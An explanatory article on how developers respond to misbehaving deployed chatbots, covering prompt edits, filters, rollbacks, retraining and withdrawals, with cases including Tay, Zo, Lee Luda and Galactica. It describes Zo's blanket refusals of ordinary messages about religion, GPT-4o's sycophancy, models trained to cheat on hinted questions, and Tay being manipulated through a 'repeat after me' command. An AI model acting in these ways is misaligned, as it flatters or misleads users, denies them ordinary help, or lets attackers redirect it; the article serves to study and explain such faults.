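# Fixes to misbehaving deployed chatbots through system prompts, filters and rollbacks

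## Where a chatbot's behavior comes from and where a fix can act

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. The widely used ones of the 2020s, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Millions of people use these chatbots, and some chatbots misbehave in public by flattering users excessively, posting antisemitic remarks or getting noticeably worse at their tasks. The developer usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. It can rewrite the instructions the model receives, block certain answers, restrict use, return to an older version, retrain the model or take the product down. Users may not be able to tell these remedies apart. An insult may stop appearing because the model has become unlikely to produce it, or because separate software now blocks it.

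### From message to answer

Before a chatbot answers a message, a filter often checks it. The filter is a separate rule or model that can block the message. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filters around the OpenAI models offered through its Azure cloud. These filters are classifiers, models that only sort text. They rate a message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale from safe to high. If a message rates above the chosen level, the system returns an error instead of an answer.

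If the message passes, the product's software combines it with other text to form the context. The context begins with the system prompt, which the developer writes and the user normally never sees. Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation; according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. The context also includes the earlier turns of the conversation, any stored memories about the user, and any web pages or posts that the software has retrieved. Instructions in the context can conflict, so developers train models to rank them by source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" running from OpenAI through outside developers to users. Models follow this ranking only as reliably as training has taught them to, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same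 document that its models do not fully match the specification.

The context then goes into the model. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The model first learns language from general text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning, in which a score called a reward signal makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. After the developer deploys the model, ordinary conversations don't change its weights.

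The model does not produce a sentence in one go. For each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) it computes a score $z_i$, and the serving software, the code and hardware that run the trained model, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i, T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The software picks the first 73% of the time at $T = 1$, 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$, and almost always when $T$ is near zero. An engineer can therefore quickly make the text more or less erratic by changing $T$, without changing the weights.

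Even with the settings fixed, identical requests can produce different token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the next-token probabilities fluctuated around an average. The hardware processes requests from different users in batches, and the results of the arithmetic vary slightly with the batch. Successive requests may also run on different machines.

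Finally, an output filter can check the answer before the app displays it. Many services show text while the model is still generating it, though, and Microsoft's system streams an answer until the filter detects something above the threshold. A user may therefore read the beginning of an answer before it is cut off.

A little notation keeps these layers apart. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $c$ for the rest of the context, $x$ for the user's message and $y$ for a possible answer. With the weights fixed, the model assigns that answer a probability

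$$p(y \mid s, c, x)$$

which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A filter then passes the answer, $F(y) = 1$, or blocks it, $F(y) = 0$. The chance that the user sees $y$ is $p(y \mid s, c, x)\,F(y)$. (An input filter does the same job on $x$ at the other end.) The weights have no letter of their own because they sit inside $p$, along with the serving software that computes it.

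### What each fix changes

| Fix | Effect in the notation | Weights in service |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | restricts which $x$ and $c$ can occur | same |
| Prompt edit | replaces $s$ | same |
| Filter | changes $F$ | same |
| Repair to serving software | corrects how the service computes $p$ | same |
| Rollback of the model | restores an earlier $p$ | older |
| Retraining | produces a new $p$ | new |
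| Withdrawal | no $y$ reaches the public | none |

Limits, prompt edits, filters and software repairs are surface fixes, which change what users see without changing the model's weights. Retraining, which does change the weights, is a training fix. If the fault is in the serving software, a surface fix to that software solves the problem completely, and retraining would waste money.

**Usage limits.** A developer can cap conversation length, block some users or switch off a feature about as fast as it can change a configuration. This helps when the misbehavior depends on particular conditions, such as a very long conversation filling up $c$. The model still responds to those conditions in the same way, so the old behavior will return if users reach them by another route or the developer lifts the limit.

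**Prompt edits** are also fast. In April 2025 OpenAI concluded over a weekend that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) records that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, while the return to an earlier model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. A new system prompt $s$ changes the input to the function $p$ but leaves the function itself the same. The behavior can therefore return when someone deletes the added line, when a user's own text outweighs it, or when the model runs somewhere the line does not apply. The last case is common. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt of its Claude apps do not apply to its API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. And where a developer has made the weights public, as Meta and DeepSeek have, whoever hosts the model chooses the prompt.

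A prompt edit can also have effects its writer didn't intend, and finding them can take much longer than writing the edit. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make its programming tool Claude Code less wordy by adding an instruction that capped final answers at 100 words for most tasks, with a tighter cap on remarks between steps. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, including one on which two models scored 3% lower with the instruction, and removed it four days after release.

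**Filters.** A filter keeps the bad answer from the user but does not change $p$, since the model still produces that answer as often as before. A developer can add a filter faster if a suitable classifier already exists. Tightening the threshold on an existing category only requires changing a setting, but a new kind of fault may need a new classifier, and some faults are hard to define for one. Microsoft's categories range from hate speech to leaked personal data, and none of them covers flattery. The behavior returns with any phrasing that the classifier misses. It can also return when the filter fails, since Microsoft's service still completes a request, unfiltered, if the filtering system is down or too slow.

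**Repairs to serving software.** The weights may be fine while the serving software runs them incorrectly or gives them the wrong input. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A repair can be quick to install, but finding the fault is often slow. A bug that Anthropic introduced into Claude Code on March 26, 2026 discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which damaged $c$. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and shipped the repair on April 10. Such a repair lasts until a change to the code or hardware introduces a new error, and it doesn't fix faults from training.

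**Rollback.** Restoring an earlier system prompt or an earlier version of the code is a surface fix, like any other edit. Rolling back the model is neither a surface fix nor a training fix, because users get different weights but nobody has trained anything. It removes whatever the latest update added and restores whatever the older version had, including its faults. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy, flattery at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests, in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which accompanied the rollback, announced further work on training techniques and system prompts, which implies that restoring the older model was not a complete fix. A rollback also requires an older version that the developer can still run and that users will accept. The fault can return with the next update if the developer trains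 it by the same method that caused the problem.

**Retraining** is the slow option. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training, so the weights changed every two or three months. Retraining is the only one of these fixes that can make a fault less likely at its source without discarding everything the model has learned since the last good version. Two experiments from 2026 give some reason for caution about whether the improvement lasts.

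He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints at wrong answers, then trained them to stop. They measured how often a model switched to the hinted answer on questions it got right without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate was 70.3% after the training to cheat and 5.9% after fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples. Further training raised the rate again, to 11.1% after 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints and to 35.5% after 2,000 of the original cheating examples.

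They got more durable results with their own method, which starts some of the practice answers partway through a bad one so that the training rewards recovering from a mistake. This method lowered the rate to 2.0%, and the same two rounds of further training raised it to 4.1% and 21.8%. On a smaller model, though, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against the larger number of cheating examples. GPT-OSS-20B had originally taken the hint 26.1% of the time, so unrelated training brought back part of the fault but still left the model better than it had been at the start. But a commercial chatbot goes through further post-training all the time, so a developer that corrects a fault in one update has to check for it again in the next.

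In the other experiment, the fault persisted under conditions that the usual tests did not cover. A model trained to write insecure code is known to also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o this bad training and then up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Harmful answers to the standard questions fell to about 0.1%. When the system prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, which resembles the bad training data, the figure was 0.41%. At that rate, a tester who drew 100 answers would see no harmful ones about two times in three. The effect was far larger when the good and bad examples were mixed in a single training run. With one fifth insecure code, harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard test but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt. A test samples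 $p$ at particular values of $s$, $c$ and $x$, and a clean result at those values is weak evidence about the others.

Taking a chatbot offline is the most certain way to stop it, and it can be nearly immediate if the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers. The fault remains in the model's weights, however, so relaunching the same model would bring it back. If the weights are already public, the developer can shut down only its own service, and other people's copies will keep running.

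### Five questions for each case

Announcements after an incident tend to say that the company has "fixed" or "addressed" the problem, words that fit every row of the table. Five questions make the cases from 2016 to 2026 comparable:

1. What did users see?
2. Which layer did the developer change?
3. Did the weights in service change?
4. What cause did the developer state, and on what evidence?
5. Did the behavior come back?

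The fourth question is the hardest to answer well. A root cause is the earliest identifiable change or condition without which the misbehavior would not have occurred. The natural way to establish one is to remove the suspected cause, keep everything else fixed and see whether the behavior stops. Anthropic did roughly this with the Claude Code prompt, removing lines and measuring the effect of each. OpenAI gave a weaker account of GPT-4o's flattery, an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, may have combined to cause it. Some developers name a cause without reporting any test.

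The system prompt $s$ and the weights act together, so blaming the prompt for bad behavior can be correct but incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model malicious, a technique meant to stop the bad habit from spreading to other situations. When they then tested the model under various harmless system prompts, one that began "You tell it like it is" and went on to dismiss worries about political correctness produced especially many harmful answers. It did not do so in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. Almost the same words appear in the prompt that xAI, the maker of Grok, blamed for the chatbot's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The experiment shows that a line of text can cause harmful answers in one model and have almost no effect in another, so blaming the prompt doesn't explain why a model's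 weights responded to it as they did. Grok was trained differently, so the experiment does not show what happened inside it.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the behavior hasn't come back. Users may have stopped trying to trigger it or may not recognize a milder form, and the developer may have retired the model. The best evidence comes from repeating the original test on the current version, which outsiders can sometimes do.

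### What outsiders can check

Published system prompts are the most direct evidence, where they exist. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI had put its Grok prompts online after an incident that May, that Anthropic disclosed its prompts in part, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their leading systems. Even companies that mean to publish their prompts leave gaps. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off, but not the other versions. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the history of xAI's published prompts lacked the sentence about telling it like it is. xAI was updating the public collection by hand. When companies publish nothing, outsiders depend on leaks. In *A comparison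 of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025), Willison could compare ChatGPT's instructions from before and after the flattery fix only because someone had coaxed both texts out of the chatbot.

Outsiders can also send the same requests repeatedly and compare the results. *You've Changed*, a 2025 paper, does this with long samples of ordinary text and a standard statistical test of whether two samples have the same origin. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper method for services that reveal token probabilities. They request a single token, average its probabilities over many requests and look for a shift larger than the usual variation. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year. They followed 189 model endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

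Such tests detect that something changed but not in which layer, because new weights, a new system prompt and new graphics chips can all shift the same probabilities. Most tests also go through an API, while the public uses an app with its own prompt, memory and filters. When Claude Code performed poorly for weeks in the spring of 2026, the API was unaffected, so tests run through it would have missed the problem.

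Outsiders have to rely on the developer for the rest: which reward signals it used, what its own tests showed before launch, how many users met the fault, and often whether the weights changed at all. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about suspected changes. Two, including xAI, did not reply, and two others said they could not share details. In a follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected changes using only the output text. They looked for prompts at which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied, because the slightest change to the model breaks the tie. Over 23 days they saw lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, showing that the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

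## Microsoft's Tay and its successor Zo, which avoided whole topics

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American woman and was aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Microsoft described it as an experiment in "conversational understanding". The company suspended Tay after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets, by which time it had posted Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler and abuse of women. The evidence that Tay learned racism from its users is weaker than the popularity of that account suggests. This matters because a bot that repeats whatever people dictate needs a different fix from one that has learned to produce the same text itself.

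### How Tay worked

Tay predates the large language models behind ChatGPT and Grok. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymized public data and material written by professional comedians. They planned for it to learn more patterns of language from its conversations after launch, so Tay's users, unlike those of a present-day chatbot, were supposed to change the bot by talking to it. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

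Fixed rules produced some of Tay's other behavior. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom police put in a chokehold in 2014. Tay also had a picture game, in which it circled a face and wrote a caption over it. It repeated any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Microsoft never published the design, so outsiders have had to infer how these parts fitted together.

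Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and baited it more or less at random for hours. They got some laughs, but Thomas saw no sign that they had changed the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user came across the phrase "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions for using it on 4chan.

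BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues, but it made the remark when the same user used the "repeat after me" command. In the picture game, users sent in photographs of Hitler, and Tay captioned them with approving slang.

Microsoft may have tried a surface fix while Tay was still running. Some users had tried to get Tay to endorse Gamergate, an online campaign known for harassing women in the video game industry, and one of its replies on the subject was "i think i do". Tay later began answering questions about Gamergate with nearly identical condemnations. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Tay's editorial staff had stepped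 in. Thomas attributed the same replies to an anti-trolling rule, which staff could have added that day. Microsoft also spent hours deleting the worst tweets. Just after midnight, Tay posted that it needed sleep and went offline.

### Text repeated on command and text produced unprompted

The Twitter threads are direct evidence of repetition, since anyone who opened one could see the command, the dictated text and Tay's copy of it. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and concluded in *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less than a day* (2016) that "many" of the nastiest were copies. Davi Ottenheimer went further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, writing that he had analyzed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause of the objectionable ones. He posted only a small sample, which he called non-random, and The Verge gave no count.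 Dictation certainly explains a lot of the abuse, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much. Press coverage probably understated it, since users would share screenshots of Tay's final line without the command above it.

Tay also produced offensive text that nobody had dictated. It replied that the comedian Ricky Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism" when asked whether he was an atheist. It answered "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened. It responded to the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender athlete, by calling her a hero in one tweet and denying that she was a woman in another. The Verge confirmed that neither tweet was a repeated phrase.

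It is much harder to establish whether Tay had learned such things from its attackers. IEEE Spectrum states that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language. A case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes the same claim and classes the episode as poisoning of Tay's data through the repeat command; PromptRiskDB reproduces the study. IEEE Spectrum's example, the Gervais tweet, is weak evidence. Thomas thought it looked like ordinary garbled output from software that associates Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and fits them into a stock sentence. Tay could easily have picked up those associations from the public data it was trained on before launch.

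Thomas at first made the same claim as MITRE, that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came out again later. He then looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day. His failed search is some evidence against the claim but doesn't rule it out, because he was one blogger without access to the code and Microsoft was deleting tweets at the time.

Learning from users can corrupt a bot. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he activated it. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic user, then left the bot running to see if it would recover. Months later it was better but still made the occasional racist remark. Microsoft could have run an equivalent check on Tay by asking the version it had launched that morning the Gervais question, or by searching the logs for users' messages that resembled the answer.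 If it did either, it never published the result.

### The vulnerability Microsoft did not describe

Microsoft gave differing explanations for Tay's behavior. In an email on March 24, it attributed the inappropriate responses to Tay's learning and said they reflected the kinds of interaction some people were having with the bot. In another statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, gave the fullest account on March 25 in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He apologized and wrote that the company had implemented "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot before launch. He said a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had then exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify, and that Microsoft had made "a critical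 oversight for this specific attack".

The repeat command is the obvious candidate for the vulnerability. If so, the root cause was a rule that somebody wrote or left in, and deleting it would have stopped most of the abuse without changing what Tay had learned. Thomas blamed poor quality control. He noticed that ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library, includes the same command, and suggested that Microsoft had inherited it, but the similarity doesn't prove that.

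If the vulnerability was instead that Tay learned from strangers without review, Microsoft needed to change how it collected training data. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, said that her company already required a human supervisor to approve anything its bots retained for use with all users, though the bots could remember details within a single conversation. According to Kunze, 4chan users had organized several failed attempts to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku.

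Lee's account also does not explain Tay's filters. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, but Fortune (2016) concluded on March 24 that the company apparently had no automated filter on specific terms such as racist labels. One tweet that Microsoft deleted combined a racial slur with a call for genocide, so any such filter either did not check dictated text or checked it badly. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar said at the time that a blacklist of terms would not have been hard to make.

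Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. But Tay came back on March 30 and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, until Microsoft took it down and made the account private. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said it had put Tay online by accident during testing. The accident suggests that Microsoft had poor control of its test system, but Tay was online too briefly to show whether the original fault remained. Microsoft never relaunched Tay.

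### Zo

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot was Zo. On December 5, *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) reported its debut. Zo started on Kik and spread to Facebook Messenger, Skype, Twitter and GroupMe. Like Tay, it had the persona of a teenage girl, but Microsoft had set it up to avoid politics and religion.

The writer Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin chatted with Zo periodically for more than a year and described the results in a July 2018 Quartz article, *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied that it hated that this was happening to her and asked what had happened. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo replied "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion", or used one of several other canned refusals. The messages differ only in the words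 "for being Muslim", so comparing them is a small experiment. The article doesn't give a count of trials, but Stuart-Ulin found that flagged words led to a refusal every time, whatever surrounded them.

Zo was barred from discussing Jews, Arabs, the Middle East and well-known American politicians, among other subjects. For much of the year it reacted badly to the names of Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting. It gave a friendly answer to a mention of church but brushed off a user who said a song had "played at my bar mitzvah". If a user persisted, Zo left the conversation with a line such as "like im better than u bye".

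Zo also discussed subjects it was supposed to avoid. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter typed the name of the politician Sarah Palin, and Zo replied that it didn't discuss politics. The reporter then asked what it thought about healthcare. Zo answered in its fourth message, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent" (original spelling, as quoted by Neowin). When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo commented on the years of intelligence gathering that had led to his capture.

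Microsoft said it had taken action to eliminate such behavior, but didn't describe the action. It also said that these responses were rare, and that controversial answers were a problem because they wouldn't encourage people to keep chatting.

A rule that looks for barred words in the user's message would be expected to fail this way, because "healthcare" contains none. A second list that checked Zo's own output for "Quran" would have missed the misspelling "quaran". It is uncertain whether Zo worked this way. Microsoft told Quartz that it combined machine learning, "semantic models", rules and "real-time human injection", and declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" set off a refusal.

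### What a blacklist can separate

A keyword blacklist is the simplest kind of filter. With $B$ as the list of banned strings and $y$ as a possible answer, the filter $F$ from the previous section becomes

$$F(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any string in } B \text{ occurs in } y \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A developer can apply the same test to the user's message and send a canned reply if it matches. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) examines one public example, wordfilter, a program for Twitter bots that discards a tweet if any part of it matches the list. To catch variants of a slur, a list may contain only the stem, and the stem of a slur against Pakistanis also occurs in "Pakistan". Darius Kazemi, who wrote wordfilter, said he was willing to lose words like "Pakistan" to avoid letting slurs through.

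That is a reasonable choice for a bot that posts jokes. For a chatbot that is supposed to talk with everybody, Schlesinger and her coauthors object, it makes an entire country and its diaspora invisible. (O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism came partly from inside the company.)

Developers can handle spelling variations by writing better patterns, but separating abuse from reports of abuse is harder because someone who reports abuse usually has to name the group that the abuser named. Suppose that 1,000 messages mention Muslims and 50 of them are abusive. A rule that refuses every message containing "Muslim" blocks all 50, but it also blocks 950 harmless messages, including some from people describing abuse they received. Removing the word from the list lets all 1,000 through.

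Filtering on longer phrases helps only a little. Quartz contrasts "We're all Jews here" with "They're all Jews here", which can be an antisemitic remark. But a guest at a synagogue dinner might write the same sentence innocently. A filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish the two uses, however sophisticated it is. It also needs the context, including who is speaking, to whom, and what came before.

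Schlesinger and her coauthors also argue that language software in general grew out of the study of syntax and mostly put aside pragmatics, the study of how context and use give words their meaning. In their own chat with Zo, for example, they said they liked A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they asked what it thought, it answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeast of North America. They found this demeaning because it treated one Indigenous nation as interchangeable with another. A blacklist could hardly have stopped the reply, since the name of a people is not a slur.

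### Who gained and who paid

Zo ran for more than two years and, by Microsoft's count, had over 100 million conversations without a public collapse like Tay's. Topic avoidance probably deserves some of the credit, since it worked in the Palin exchange and many users must have tried similar bait. How much credit is hard to judge, because topic avoidance was not the only difference between the two bots. Microsoft said in 2017 that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, while Tay was brought down by one. Many of Zo's conversations were also private, while Tay's worst replies went out on a public feed. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had the same technological backbone as Tay, but Microsoft said that the technology had evolved.

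Zo's avoidance of whole topics mainly harmed the people Tay had insulted. A Muslim teenager who told Zo about being bullied got a snub, and a Jewish teenager couldn't mention a bar mitzvah, even though Microsoft had designed Zo for teenagers. IEEE Spectrum describes the avoidance as a way to ensure that Zo didn't offend people, but its refusal to discuss their lives offended some of them.

This harm came from Zo reacting to what the user wrote, and Microsoft could have avoided part of it with even a crude filter on the chatbot's output instead. A list of slurs applied to Tay's posts would have stopped much of the worst text, whether users had dictated it or Tay had learned it. The same list would not have blocked Zo's sympathetic reply about bullying, which contains no religious word and would have suited both of Stuart-Ulin's messages.

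There was a reason to avoid whole topics, though. "It was made up" is harmless unless it follows a question about the Holocaust, and the meaning of "i think i do" also depends on the question. A list of banned words won't catch these answers. A developer using only keywords can prevent them only by refusing the question, and if it doesn't trust its model on a subject, it may sensibly prefer a refusal to a denial of genocide.

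Zo's canned lines treated anyone who used a flagged word as a troll, though a short apology would have blocked the subject just as well. The chatbot company Automat used models to try to distinguish angry customers from people who swore at a bot for no reason. Its chief executive told Quartz that the approach worked "really well" but gave no figures.

Schlesinger and her coauthors wanted developers to go further. They proposed training chatbots on conversations in which people discuss race well, building specialized bots that could pass a conversation to one another, and making neural networks easier to adjust when they learn something harmful. They did not build or test any of this, and they acknowledged that good data would require paying people to create it. By contrast, a developer in Microsoft's position in March 2016 could have deployed a blacklist the same day.

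Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment in July 2018, Zo's refusals became milder for some terms. When a user mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", Zo would try to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. Its response to "Muslim" stayed the same. Microsoft declined to say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss these subjects, and it shut the bot down in stages between March and September 2019.

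## Chatbots and demos withdrawn soon after launch

Microsoft suspended Tay within a day and never relaunched it. Other developers have since withdrawn systems after public complaints, and some of those systems came back. Withdrawing a system does not change the model's weights, and it blocks only the means of access that the developer controls. The four cases below differ considerably in how much the developer withdrew.

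| System | Withdrawn | Complaint | Still available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda, ScatterLab's companion chatbot | January 2021 | Hateful remarks about minorities | Nothing |
| Galactica, Meta's science model | November 2022 | Invented papers and false science | The weights |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini app | February 2024 | Historical errors and refusals to depict white people | The rest of the app |
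| Gemma, Google's open-weight model, in AI Studio | October 2025 | Invented allegations against a senator | The weights and an API |

### Lee Luda and its borrowed sentences

ScatterLab, a South Korean start-up, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. According to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021), the bot told one user that it found lesbians "disgusting", used a racial slur for Black people, and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them". ScatterLab announced the bot's suspension on January 11, 19 days after launch, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, chief executive Kim Jong-youn promised to bring the bot back after fixing its weaknesses.

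Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarizes a privacy investigation by South Korea's data protection commission that revealed how Luda worked. ScatterLab ran two apps that collected people's messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. One of the apps estimated how fond a couple were of each other. The company trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 people. It then built a reply database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written in private chats about other things, and programmed Luda to answer by using its training to pick one of them.

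That probably explains some of the hate speech. "Yuck, I really hate them" is an ordinary thing to write about cockroaches, but it becomes hateful when a program selects it as the reply to a question about trans people. Kim made a similar point in an interview with Chea (2021), *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, about "I don't like that person", which is discriminatory only in some contexts. ScatterLab could have looked up the offensive replies in its database to see what their writers had meant, but Kim's explanation in the interview was about the word filter. About 2,000 people had tried the bot over roughly six months before launch, and the company had banned biased and violent words that it found in their conversations. That list was "insufficient" once 820,000 people talked to Luda. A longer list would have had the same problem as Microsoft's bots, since "Yuck, I really hate them" contains no word worth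 banning.

On April 28, 2021, the commission fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. The apps' login terms had mentioned "New Service Development", which the commission did not accept as explicit consent to building a chatbot. The company had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. The commission found no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Kim said that ScatterLab had stripped all letters and numbers from its database, but he may have meant only the reply database, which would make the two accounts compatible. He also said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or had parts obscured. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered damages of up to 400,000 won per person and rejected the argument that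 training the bot counted as scientific research. ScatterLab appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

Luda's data had been used without proper consent, a problem that no prompt or filter could have fixed. ScatterLab said it had erased the old databases, and it asked users of one of the apps for permission again. On October 27, 2022, it relaunched Luda on its own platform with a new model that generates sentences instead of retrieving them. This training fix removed the mechanism by which Luda had repeated private messages. ScatterLab also added surface fixes, including a model that detects abusive users and a system of penalties for them.

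Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, reports that 99.56% of the new bot's replies were safe in a random sample, against a target of 99%. The article doesn't give the sample's size or a figure for the old bot. Even at that rate, someone who talks to the companion all day will probably see an unsafe reply. If each reply independently has a 0.44% chance of being unsafe, a user who receives 300 of them has a 73% chance of seeing at least one.

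Some users had become attached to Luda and missed it after it was taken down. Kim said that many wrote to the company afterwards, one of them because Luda had wished them a happy birthday when their parents forgot. OpenAI encountered the same kind of attachment on a larger scale when it retired GPT-4o.

### Galactica

Meta's Papers with Code team trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens of scientific text to summarize research, write encyclopedia articles and suggest citations. The public demo lasted three days in November 2022. Vice reported that it attributed nonexistent papers to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on several topics and found every answer wrong or biased, though it "sounded right and authoritative". The demo's filter also drew complaints, including from the computer scientist Willie Agnew, who got no results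 for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS".

Meta took the Galactica demo down on November 17, saying only that it had "paused" it in light of feedback. A year later Joelle Pineau, the company's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the purpose was to make sure people "were not misled into using it". She thought the public had mistaken a research project for a product. Her view fits the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after the Galactica demo came down and which also made things up. Galactica's lead author, Ross Taylor, was more critical of his own team. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), he wrote that eight overstretched people had released a base model, one without post-training, "without checks". They had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination, the invention of plausible falsehoods.

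In a later interview with Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said that people would be astonished if they knew the true reasons the demo came down, and that he wasn't sure he could discuss them. Pineau's account is the best public one, but it may be incomplete.

In the same interview, Taylor attributed some of the false citations to the temperature setting. The team had raised it to 0.7 for the demo because the prose read better, although it made the citations less accurate. In the two-token example from the first section, a temperature of 0.7 gives the less likely token a 19% chance of being chosen, while a temperature near zero gives it almost none. Every token in a citation has to be right, so the chance of an error accumulates with each one. If Taylor is right, Meta could have fixed part of the problem by lowering this one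 setting in the serving software.

Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the documentation for Meta's Galactica model, warns that the model often hallucinates, especially about less-cited science, and that training on good academic text does not prevent this. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved the demo, given Meta's reputation at the time.

Galactica's demo did not return, but the model's weights have stayed available for download. On November 18, Hugging Face (2022), which hosts them, turned off the feature for trying the model in a browser but left the files up. In 2026 the page still showed 701 downloads in a month. Those users need considerable hardware and presumably know what they are getting, so the withdrawal did protect casual visitors, who were most likely to mistake an invented paper for a real one.

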